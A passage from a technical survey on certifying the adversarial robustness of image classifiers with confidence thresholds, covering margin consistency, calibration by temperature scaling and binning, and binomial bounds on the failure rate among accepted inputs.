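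Attempts to compute a radius from the outputs alone have this problem. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) multiply the gap between the output for the correct class and the largest other output by √(π/2), about 1.25, and present the result as a certified radius. The formula can't be correct for every classifier. Suppose the input is a single number x and the logits are 100(x − 0.5) and 0. At x = 0.6 the softmax outputs are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the formula gives a radius of 1.25, but the boundary is only 0.1 away. In their experiments, adjusting a temperature raised one network's average computed radius from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing any predictions. The number may still be useful for comparing networks. After the adjustment, its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 networks had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on attacks, up from 0.66. But a good ranking of networks does not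 show that the score correctly ranks the inputs of any one network.

Kalita and Singh replace the unknown constant with a measurement. They apply six mild changes, including rotation, blur and JPEG compression, to each image in an unlabelled sample and record how far the logits move. They multiply each image's largest movement by √2 and use a high quantile of the results as a threshold on the logit margin. With 999 images and an error limit of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value. A new image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of both having a margin above the threshold and being classified differently after one of the six changes.

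The limit held in all 84 of their runs, but it too is a joint probability, and it covers only those six changes. Extending it to worst-case perturbations would require knowing the largest logit movement anywhere within ρ. An attack gives only a lower bound on that movement, so a threshold based on attacks could be too low.

### Evidence that margins rank inputs correctly

A threshold on a score separates robust inputs from fragile ones perfectly if every robust input scores higher than every fragile one, even if the score implies no robustness radius. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a network margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger robustness radius. It proves that a network has this property exactly when, for every required radius, some threshold on the margin separates the robust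 inputs from the fragile ones. A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this property, because it keeps inputs with large margins away from the decision boundary, but inputs with small margins may also be far from it.

No real network is perfectly margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 image classifiers come. All 32 had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers used an attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and took the perturbation's size as the radius. They then compared the radii with the logit margins using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs ranked in the same order by both measures minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight have the same order under both measures.

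They also tested how well the margin detects fragile images. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen robust image has a larger margin than a randomly chosen fragile one. The last column gives the share of robust images rejected by a threshold high enough to reject 95% of the fragile ones. The table includes smaller tests on ImageNet and on networks trained against Euclidean perturbations.

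| Networks | Required radius | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| XU80, on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DI0, on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 5 on ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |
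| 10 on CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |

For most of these networks, then, a threshold on the margin removes fragile images far more often than robust ones. The exceptions matter because they can't be identified from their general performance. XU80 classifies 64% of images correctly under attack, among the best results in the study, but its margins poorly indicate which images are robust.

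Even a good ranking may leave too many fragile inputs above the threshold. In the main experiment, the networks classified between 24% and 45% of all images correctly but not robustly, so fragile images were common. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 images are fragile and 6,000 are robust, and a threshold that rejects 95% of the fragile images also rejects 20% of the robust ones. The system then accepts 200 fragile images and 4,800 robust ones, a conditional failure rate of 4%. Meeting a limit of 1% would require a higher threshold, which would lower the acceptance rate.

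Weak consistency can be partly repaired. For XU80 and DI0, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the radius from the classifier's internal features, using 5,000 images with radii estimated by attack. This raised τ from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80 and from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0. The share of robust images lost fell from 83% to 33% for XU80 and from 83% to 51% for DI0. The features evidently contained information about the radius that the logits did not.

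The radii come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true radii. To check them, the researchers compared the share of images that were classified correctly and had a radius above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The study ranks images by logit margin. With more than two classes, the softmax score can rank them differently, so an operator who plans to use the softmax score has to test it separately.

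Independent replications appear scarce. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours, and warns that the distance to the boundary has little interpretive value in networks without adversarial training. *RAT* (2025) does the reverse, using an estimate of the robustness radius as a confidence measure to find misclassified inputs. On many benchmarks it detected errors better than the usual confidence measures. The radius and the softmax score must have ranked inputs differently on those benchmarks, because identical rankings would have detected errors equally well.

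### Why equal margins can hide unequal risks

The clean margin omits how steeply the logits change around the input. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate this from randomly perturbed copies of the input. They observe that the copies' margins are nearly normally distributed when the perturbations are small. The chance that a random perturbation changes the class is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. A threshold on the margin would not separate two inputs that both have a mean margin of 5, even if their standard deviations differ. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a class change is about 3 in 10 million, and with a standard deviation of 2.5 it is about 2.3%.

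They tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten characters, with 200 perturbed copies of each of 800 generated characters. On 60 of the characters they also ran a slower procedure designed for rare events and used the results to correct the quick estimates for the rest. In just under two hours, they estimated that for 95.0% of characters, a random perturbation has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the class. Over 30 repetitions, that percentage had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 2.7 points when the slow procedure ran alone for slightly longer on 70 characters. The quick estimates were less reliable for larger perturbations, where the margins depart further from a normal distribution.

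The mean and spread of the margins can predict how an input responds to random noise, at least for this network. They may not predict the input's robustness radius, because random noise rarely produces the small perturbations that change the class.

### Confident but fragile inputs in ordinary networks

Nearly all the evidence for a useful ranking comes from networks trained on attacked images. Ngnawé and colleagues leave out networks with zero accuracy under attack, because they have no robust inputs to separate from fragile ones. If every input is fragile at the required radius, the conditional failure rate is 100% at any threshold. The same network may have some robust inputs at a smaller radius, where a ranking could still exist, but published measurements for ordinary networks are hard to find.

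Kalita and Singh provide some indirect evidence that inputs with high scores can have small radii. They attacked images with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel and tested whether low softmax scores could distinguish the attacked images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The attacked image had the higher score in about 63% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image. When an attack succeeds, the attacked image is fragile, because the original is within 2/255 of it and is classified differently. These inputs are artificial, so the result does not show how many natural inputs are both confident and fragile.

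### Drawing the fragile-share curve

Published results don't settle whether a particular network's confidence score separates robust inputs from fragile ones, so one has to measure it. The check needs a set of inputs from the expected distribution that are used neither in training nor in the certification sample. A robustness oracle labels each input robust or fragile at the required ρ. One then sorts the inputs by confidence score and calculates, for every threshold, the acceptance rate and the share of accepted inputs that are fragile.

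The 1,000 invented inputs from earlier give four points on such a curve. The last column shows what a score unrelated to robustness would produce with the same 106 fragile inputs.

| Threshold | Acceptance rate | Fragile among accepted | With an unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 106 of 1,000 (10.6%) | 106 of 1,000 (10.6%) |
| 0.90 | 80% | 16 of 800 (2.0%) | 85 of 800 (10.6%) |
| 0.95 | 70% | 6 of 700 (0.9%) | 74 of 700 (10.6%) |
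| 0.99 | 50% | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |

Plotting the fragile share against the acceptance rate is better than plotting it against the threshold, because two networks can use very different scales. A threshold of 0.99 can be strict for one network and lax for the other, but accepting half of all inputs means the same for both. Points at low acceptance rates need interval estimates because they are based on few fragile inputs, and a count of 2 out of 500 could easily have been 5.

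A rank correlation summarizes the ordering in one number. Kendall's τ requires an estimated radius for every input, so the oracle has to search for the smallest successful perturbation. If the oracle only determines whether an input is fragile at ρ, one can compute the AUROC, which is about 0.91 for the inputs in the table (counting ties within a band as half). Neither number can replace the curve, because both give equal weight to mistakes throughout the ranking, while the guarantee depends only on the inputs above the threshold. For example, a score could rank the bottom half of inputs perfectly and the top half at random, which would give a respectable correlation but no improvement at any threshold above the median.

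The choice of oracle can also distort the curve. A verifier that runs out of time leaves some inputs undecided, and counting these as fragile makes the curve too high. An attack that misses adversarial perturbations makes the curve too low, and the attack may miss more of them at high scores. Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss computed from the softmax output. When the score rounds to 1, that gradient can vanish, which stalls the attack and makes the input look robust even if the boundary is close. An attack that works directly on the difference between two logits avoids this problem and is especially worth running on the highest-scoring inputs.

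The next step is to look at the most confident fragile inputs individually, because a higher threshold would remove them last. Some may be data errors, such as a blank image or a picture of two objects. Others may come mostly from one class, in which case a separate curve for each class is more informative. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation held within every class in a strongly margin-consistent network but varied considerably from class to class in a weakly consistent one. Recording the score after the perturbation also helps, because if most perturbed inputs fall below the threshold, a guarantee based on the symmetric definition may still be possible.

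### What a flat curve means

If the curve is flat, accepted inputs are fragile as often as inputs in general, and raising the threshold only makes the system accept fewer predictions. A bound on the conditional failure rate would still be valid, but it would be no better than a bound for all inputs, and it would be harder to establish from fewer accepted inputs.

A flat curve near zero means that almost all inputs are robust at the required ρ, so the threshold is unnecessary. A flat curve near 100% means that almost none are, as expected of an ordinary network facing strong attacks. In that case no score can help, and one has to accept a smaller ρ or change the classifier through adversarial training, a small Lipschitz constant or smoothing. If the curve is flat in between, some inputs are robust but the score doesn't separate them from the fragile ones. A different score, such as the logit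 margin or a radius predicted from the network's features, may then work better.

A curve can also fall at first and then level off. Suppose the fragile share drops from 10% to 3% as the acceptance rate falls to 60%, and stays at 3% below that. The score helps reject the worst inputs, but no threshold can meet a 1% limit. If the curve rises again at the lowest acceptance rates, the most confident inputs are more fragile than those just below them, and a stricter threshold would make the guarantee worse.

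## Calibrating the score before setting a threshold

A bound on a classifier's conditional failure rate can hold even if the classifier is not calibrated. Blohm and colleagues use softmax scores without calibrating them. Their proof uses only each sampled input's score and robustness radius, and it does not depend on what the score means. The bound would hold even if the threshold were set on an image's average brightness, although it would probably show that bright images are about as fragile as dark ones. The only condition is that one fixes the score function before drawing the certification sample.

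Calibration still affects the guarantee because it determines what a threshold such as 0.99 means to a reader and, with three or more classes, can change which inputs the threshold selects.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into K groups by confidence score and compares, in each group B_k, the share of correct predictions, acc(B_k), with the average score, conf(B_k):

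ECE = Σ_k (|B_k| / N) · |acc(B_k) − conf(B_k)|,

where |B_k| is the number of predictions in the group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.70 and are right 60% of the time, 300 average 0.92 and are right 85% of the time, and 500 average 0.99 and are right 97% of the time. The gaps are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.2 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.07 + 0.5 · 0.02, or about 0.05.

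Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all inputs, so it can be lower than the error among the inputs that a threshold accepts. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give the example of a model that predicts a probability of 0.2 for 90% of inputs and 0.8 for the rest, when the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. The model's ECE is 0.11, but its error at 0.8 is 0.2.

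The estimate of calibration error also depends on how predictions are grouped. If a group mixes overconfident and underconfident predictions, their errors cancel and the estimate is too low. Very small groups make it too high, because chance differences between accuracy and score count as error. Two networks' estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same grouping and a similar number of inputs.

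### Temperature scaling

The most popular way to calibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommended in 2017 as the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides every logit z_j by the same positive number T before the softmax, so the score becomes

conf_T(x) = exp(z_max / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_max is the largest logit. A T above 1 lowers the scores, and a T below 1 raises them. To fit T, one takes labelled inputs that the network did not train on and minimizes the average cross-entropy,

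−(1/N) Σ_i ln p_T(y_i | x_i),

where p_T(y_i | x_i) is the scaled softmax output for the correct class of input i. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this loss is convex in 1/T, so simple search methods find the minimum.

The fit fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration inputs. Lowering T then always reduces the loss, so the best T is zero, which pushes every score to 1. A classifier with 99% accuracy has about a 13% chance of classifying all of 200 calibration inputs correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out values of T below 1 or adding a small penalty to the loss.

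As with the rescaled one-number classifier, temperature scaling leaves every predicted class and robustness radius unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted vector, which can change predictions and move the decision boundaries, so one has to run the robustness oracle on the network with the calibration step attached.

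### What a threshold means after scaling

As derived earlier, a scaled score of κ implies a margin of at least T · ln(κ/(1 − κ)) between the original logits. A threshold of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a different minimum margin at each temperature. With two classes, one can also calculate the threshold on the unscaled score that accepts the same inputs.

| T | Margin required by a score of 0.99 | Equivalent unscaled threshold, two classes |
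|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Suppose someone certifies a two-class network at κ = 0.99 and an engineer later calibrates it with T = 2. The certificate still holds if the engineer changes the threshold to 0.909, which is what a score of 0.99 becomes after scaling, because the system then accepts exactly the same inputs. If the engineer keeps 0.99, the system accepts only some of the certified inputs, and the failure rate among those can be higher than the certified average. If T were 0.5, keeping 0.99 would admit inputs that the certificate does not cover.

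### When scaling reorders the inputs

With three or more classes, converting the threshold may not be possible. Let m_i be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of rival class i. The scaled score is

conf_T(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_i e^(−m_i/T)).

The table shows two inputs to a three-class network.

| Input | Gaps to the two rival classes | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
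| B | 1.5 and 20 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

At T = 1, a threshold of 0.80 accepts B and rejects A, while at T = 0.5, a threshold of 0.96 does the reverse. The order of their scores switches at about T = 0.72, so no threshold at one temperature reproduces both decisions at the other. A guarantee for the unscaled score then does not carry over to the scaled score, which has to be certified separately.

At low temperatures, the class with the second-highest logit dominates the sum, so the ranking approaches one by logit margin. At high temperatures, all the other classes contribute substantially, and the ranking approaches one by the average gap between the top logit and the others. With two classes, the margin is the only gap, so the score rises with it at every temperature and the order never changes.

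The radius that a Lipschitz constant guarantees depends on the logit margin, the smallest gap between the top logit and any other. Calibrating an overconfident network usually requires a temperature T above 1, which makes the ranking of inputs by score follow their ranking by margin less closely. For n classes, a score of s is compatible with any margin from T · ln(s/(1 − s)) up to that value plus T · ln(n − 1). With 1,000 classes, this range is 6.9 wide at T = 1 and 13.8 wide at T = 2. Calibration could therefore make the score a better guide to correctness but a worse guide to robustness. Redrawing the fragile-share curve with the scaled scores would show whether this has happened, and it needs no new oracle runs because the radii have not changed.

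### Scores crowded near 1

Many networks give a large share of their predictions scores very close to 1. In single-precision arithmetic, a two-class score rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so inputs with margins of 18 and 60 get the same score. If 60% of inputs score exactly 1, even the strictest usable threshold accepts all of them, and raising the threshold κ cannot remove the fragile ones.

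The rounding happens in the last step of the calculation, so one can avoid it by stopping at t, the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. Athavale and colleagues approximate the score from t, which ranks inputs in the same order as the score but does not level off. A threshold of 0.99 on the score corresponds to 4.6 on t. If only the softmax outputs are available, one can add up those of the other classes to get one minus the score. These outputs usually keep their precision until the margin reaches about 100. If a service returns only the top score, rounded to 1, this information can't be recovered.

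Even without ties, a threshold is hard to choose by value when many scores are close together. A threshold of 0.999 might accept 90% of inputs and one of 0.9999 only 40%. The alternative is to choose by quantile, sorting the scores of a separate set of inputs and using the value that, say, 80% of them reach. With 2,000 inputs, the standard error of the resulting acceptance rate is about 0.9 percentage points. For a two-class network, a quantile threshold selects the same inputs at every temperature. With more classes, the number accepted stays about the same, but the inputs may differ. Quantiles do not solve ties, since no threshold can accept only the top 50% of inputs when 60% share the top score.

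Blohm and colleagues plot some of their MNIST results against the quantile of the score instead of its value, which spreads out points that would otherwise pile up near 1.

### Evidence on calibration and fragility

Correctness and robustness are different properties, but in practice calibration error tends to be largest on fragile inputs. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used an attack to estimate each test image's Euclidean robustness radius, sorted the images by radius into ten equal groups, and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group.

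Accuracy and confidence both rose with the radius, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the most fragile images and close to zero for the most robust. On ImageNet, however, the most fragile images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set reduced overfitting.

These results also give some support for thresholds on ordinary networks, where there is little evidence about how scores relate to radii. Average scores rise with the radius, but group averages don't show how many fragile images still score above a given threshold. The extra overconfidence on fragile images also makes a threshold less effective at excluding them.

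A single temperature T cannot fully correct this pattern because it applies to fragile and robust images alike. A T high enough to remove the overconfidence on fragile images tends to make the scores of robust ones too low. Qin and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 2.5% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.1% to 4.3% on CIFAR-100. Their own method, which trains the network with less certain labels for images that are easy to attack, reduced the ECE to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100. Unlike temperature scaling, it changes the network's decision boundaries, so one would have to measure the robustness radii again.

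The same experiments tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which lowers the confidence in the labels of attacked images. Its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, worse than ordinary training. One variant on two datasets is too little evidence to tell whether adversarial training in general reduces overconfidence, so an operator should not assume that a network trained for robustness is also calibrated.

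The best-known claim about calibration is from 2017, that larger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later studies confirmed some of the 2017 findings. It also compares networks after temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro cite work from 2025 which found that calibration is fairly good after the first stage of training, but that both fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage it. These findings don't predict a particular network's calibration error, but one can measure it with labelled inputs and one ordinary prediction for each. The measurement applies only to inputs like those in the sample, and Emde, Pinto and colleagues show in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial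 Attacks* (2024) that attacks can significantly harm calibration.

### Calibrating to robustness

If the score is meant to predict robustness, one can calibrate it to robustness directly, using the same method as for correctness. The robustness oracle checks whether each calibration input's radius is at least ρ, and one then fits a function that maps the original score to the observed frequency of robust inputs. This requires oracle runs instead of the class labels needed to calibrate to correctness.

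The invented 1,000 inputs from earlier show the result when the function simply assigns each band of scores its share of robust inputs.

| Original score | Inputs | Fragile | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 200 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 and above | 500 | 2 | 0.996 |

If this new score is calibrated, every group of inputs scoring 0.98 or higher has a failure rate of at most 2%, so the inputs accepted at a threshold of 0.98 do too. A score calibrated to correctness does not guarantee this. In the example, a threshold of 0.98 on the new score accepts 700 inputs, of which 6 (0.9%) are fragile.

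If a higher original score always gets a higher robustness score, relabelling the scores does not separate robust inputs from fragile ones any better, because the system can still accept only the sets of inputs it could accept before. Relabelling can help when the fragile-share curve rises again among the most confident inputs. A fitted function can then give that top band a lower robustness score than the band below it, which lets the threshold reject the top band alone. A weak attack makes both the curve and the robustness scores too optimistic.

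### Why a guarantee at a single score needs bins

The fitted frequencies are estimates, and an operator may want a guarantee that they are close to the truth at every score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that some popular methods, which give each score a different calibrated value, cannot provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data. These methods include temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. The results cover any yes-or-no outcome, so they apply to "robust or fragile" as well as to "correct or incorrect".

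The fragile rate at an exact score is hard to estimate because a continuous score almost never takes the same value twice. Suppose that in one data source, half of the inputs at each score are fragile. In another, the inputs at each exact score are either all fragile or all robust, and the two kinds of score are interleaved too finely for any sample to reveal the pattern. Samples from the two sources look alike, but the true fragile rate at a given score is 0.5 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second, so no estimate can be close to the truth in both.

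Gupta and colleagues derive a limit from this. If a method of this kind is guaranteed, for every data source, to be within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − α, then 2ε must be at least 0.5 − α. For α = 0.1, the guaranteed error bound cannot be below 0.2, however large the sample. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) establishes a similar limit for probabilities at individual inputs. Temperature scaling can still work well on real data, where frequencies usually change smoothly with the score, but any guarantee has to rest on an assumption like this smoothness.

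Binning avoids the problem by giving all inputs in a range of scores the same calibrated value, so that many sampled inputs share it. A threshold guarantee also pools many inputs, so one can bound the conditional failure rate without assuming anything about how robustness varies with the score.

Each additional bin leaves fewer inputs for the others. For bins that hold equal numbers of calibration inputs, Gupta and Ramdas show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

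√( ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) ),

where n is the number of calibration inputs, B is the number of bins, and n/B is rounded down. The table applies the formula to 5,000 inputs with α = 0.1.

| Bins | Inputs per bin | Largest error in any bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.187 |

The suggested number of bins is 5 for 1,000 inputs, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. Using more bins allows a finer choice of threshold, since the system has to accept or reject each bin as a whole, but it makes the frequency in each bin less certain.

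An error of 0.07 is far too large for someone who wants to show that fewer than 1% of inputs in a bin are fragile. The formula ignores the fact that rates near zero vary less from sample to sample. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas give a bound that takes this into account:

√( 2V · ln(3B/α) / N_b ) + 3 · ln(3B/α) / N_b,

where N_b is the number of inputs in the bin and V is the observed variance, which equals p(1 − p) if a share p of them is fragile. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs in the bin, the error is at most 0.071 if half are fragile and 0.032 if 2% are. Getting below 0.01 takes about 1,700 inputs per bin even when none of them is fragile, or some 17,000 oracle runs for all ten bins. Exact binomial limits need fewer, but the cost still grows with the number of bins.

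### What "calibrated" means in GREAT Score

Robustness scores described as calibrated may not have been matched to observed frequencies. In *GREAT Score*, Li and colleagues choose the temperature at which a ranking of networks by average score agrees most closely with a ranking by the average size of successful attacks. They measure agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The procedure does not check what share of inputs with a given score is robust at a given distance, so a calibrated score of 1.2 does not mean that an input, or any known fraction of inputs, is robust to perturbations of size 1.2.

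The result also depends heavily on how they convert logits into outputs. They tried four methods and compared each one's ranking of their 17 CIFAR-10 networks with the attack-based ranking. A softmax with a temperature gave a correlation of −0.50, so networks with higher scores tended to be less robust. Applying a sigmoid, which maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1, and then a softmax with a temperature gave the 0.90 mentioned earlier, so they adopted this version. Because they picked the best of the four on the same 17 networks, the correlation on new networks may well be lower.

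One can still set an acceptance threshold on such a score, because it is a score function like any other. Once its temperature is fixed, one can draw a fragile-share curve and certify a threshold on a fresh sample.

### Keeping calibration and certification data apart

The procedure needs three separate sets of inputs: one to train the network, one to calibrate the score, and a certification sample to compute the bound. Networks often score close to 1 on their training inputs and classify nearly all of them correctly, so a temperature fitted on those inputs will usually be too low for new ones. The bound on the failure rate still holds in that case, because it does not require a well-calibrated score.

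Mixing the second and third sets can make the bound false. In an extreme case, someone trains a flexible model on the certification sample to predict fragility, and the model memorizes which 106 of the 1,000 inputs are fragile. It gives those inputs low scores, so none of the accepted inputs in the sample is fragile. The memorized answers do not help on new inputs, where about 10% of accepted predictions may still fail. The sampling theorem does not apply because the sample helped determine which inputs the score accepts.

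Fitting a single temperature on the certification sample is a milder violation. The temperature depends little on any one of the thousands of labels, so the damage may be small, but the proof of a bound for one threshold fixed in advance no longer applies. The guarantee of Blohm and colleagues still allows some of this fitting because it covers every threshold up to a maximum at once. With two classes, changing the temperature only moves the threshold on the logit margin, and the guarantee already covers the new threshold. The same is true of any fitted function that preserves the order of the scores. With three or more classes, a new temperature can reorder the inputs and produce an accepted set that no threshold on the original score would give, and the guarantee does not cover that set.

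If inputs are scarce, one can list a few candidate temperatures before looking at the sample and divide the permitted error probability δ among them. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.01, each candidate's bound has an error probability of 0.0005. All 20 bounds then hold simultaneously with 99% statistical confidence, so one can choose any of the 20 temperatures afterwards.

In another exception, Gupta and Ramdas prove that the same inputs can set the edges of the bins and estimate the frequencies inside them, provided that the edges are quantiles of the scores. Once the edges are known, the inputs between two of them behave like fresh random draws from that range. To keep the error within 0.1 for 90% of predictions with ten bins, the earlier theory for split samples required about 17,500 inputs, while theirs requires 1,500. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, so rounded scores need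 a small random number added to break ties. It also assumes that the oracle's results play no part in placing the edges, so moving an edge to exclude a cluster of fragile inputs would invalidate the guarantee.

The separation has to apply to the original data. Blohm and colleagues, for example, build their certification samples by adding random noise to images that the network did not train on, making many copies of each. Anyone who adds a calibration step to this procedure should divide the original images before adding the noise. Otherwise, copies of one image can end up in both sets, and a score fitted to one copy will look better than it should on another.

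A failed certification also uses up the sample. If the bound is too high and someone adjusts the calibration in response, the new score depends on the old sample, so testing it requires a new sample.

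## Bounding the failure rate at a threshold fixed in advance

Once the score function is final, the simplest guarantee to certify uses one threshold κ and one required radius ρ, both chosen before anyone looks at the certification sample. Certifying it means counting the fragile inputs in that sample and computing an upper confidence bound on their true rate.

### The procedure

One draws inputs independently from the distribution the classifier will face, computes their confidence scores, and discards every input that scores below κ. The robustness oracle then checks whether each accepted input has a radius of at least ρ. Let n be the number of accepted inputs and k the number of fragile inputs among them.

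The accepted inputs are independent draws from everything the classifier would accept, so each is fragile with the same unknown probability p, the conditional failure rate. The chance of finding at most k fragile inputs among n is then

Pr(K ≤ k) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934, is the value of p at which the chance equals δ.

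The bound holds with statistical confidence 1 − δ. If the true rate is p, the bound falls below p only when the count k is so low that a count of k or less has a probability under δ. All the counts that put the bound below p therefore have a total probability under δ.

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use an identity between the binomial and beta distributions, which implies that the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute this quantile. If 16 of the 800 accepted inputs in a fresh sample were fragile, the observed rate would be 2% and the bound, at 99% statistical confidence, would be about 3.5%.

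The result bounds the conditional failure rate directly, so it doesn't need the separate lower bound on the acceptance rate that the method of Blohm and colleagues requires. But it covers only the pair (κ, ρ) fixed at the start, while their method covers many pairs at once.

### When no accepted input is fragile

With k = 0, only the first term of the sum remains, and the chance of finding no fragile input is (1 − p)^n. To show that the failure rate is below r, this chance has to be at most δ when p equals r:

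(1 − r)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r).

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − r) reverses the inequality. For r = 1% and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so one needs 459 accepted inputs, all of them robust. For r = 5% and the same δ, 90 are enough. If one of the 459 is fragile, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

The table gives the smallest number of accepted inputs that supports a limit of r when k of them are fragile.

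| Limit r | Statistical confidence | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 5% | 99% | 90 | 130 | 259 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 135 | 181 | 324 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 | 662 | 1,307 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 688 | 920 | 1,640 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,511 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 | 6,636 | 13,105 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 | 9,230 | 16,450 |

Lowering r requires many more inputs than lowering δ by the same factor. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/r. Starting from δ = 0.01 and r = 1%, cutting δ to 0.001 adds 229 inputs, while cutting r to 0.1% adds more than 4,100. A few hundred more oracle runs are therefore enough to make an operator nearly certain of a 1% limit, but not enough to establish a much lower limit.

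Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that Li and colleagues cite in their work on handwritten characters, would require much larger samples because it does not account for how little rates near zero vary. Under it, the sample has to grow with 1/ε² for an error of ε. Even if none of the accepted inputs were fragile, it would require about 23,000 of them to show a rate below 1% with 99% statistical confidence, 50 times as many as the exact calculation. For a limit of 0.1%, it would require 2.3 million.

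### Leaving room for a few failures

A plan that allows no fragile inputs uses the fewest oracle runs, but a good classifier can easily fail it. In the invented example from earlier, 0.4% of the inputs scoring at least 0.99 were fragile. At that rate, 459 accepted inputs have only a 16% chance of including no fragile ones, so an attempt to certify a 1% bound would usually fail even though the bound holds. A plan with 1,307 accepted inputs that allows up to five fragile ones would succeed about 58% of the time. If the true rate were 0.1%, the first plan would succeed 63% of the time and the second over 99%.

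As a rule of thumb, certification is worth attempting only if the true failure rate is several times lower than the limit. The fragile-share curve, drawn from other inputs, gives a rough estimate of that rate, which helps in choosing n and the permitted k.

Both have to stay fixed once the oracle starts running. Suppose someone plans to test 459 inputs, finds one fragile, and continues to 662, the number for which one failure is allowed. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false certificate rises from 1% to 1.6%, because the classifier gets two chances to pass. Dividing δ between the two stages in advance avoids this. It is still safe to keep drawing until a set number of inputs have been accepted, because that decision depends only on the scores.

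### From accepted inputs to draws

The sample sizes count accepted inputs, so the number of inputs to draw is the sample size divided by the acceptance rate. The table gives this number for zero failures and 99% statistical confidence.

| Acceptance rate | r = 5% (90 accepted) | r = 1% (459 accepted) | r = 0.1% (4,603 accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 510 | 5,115 |
| 50% | 180 | 918 | 9,206 |
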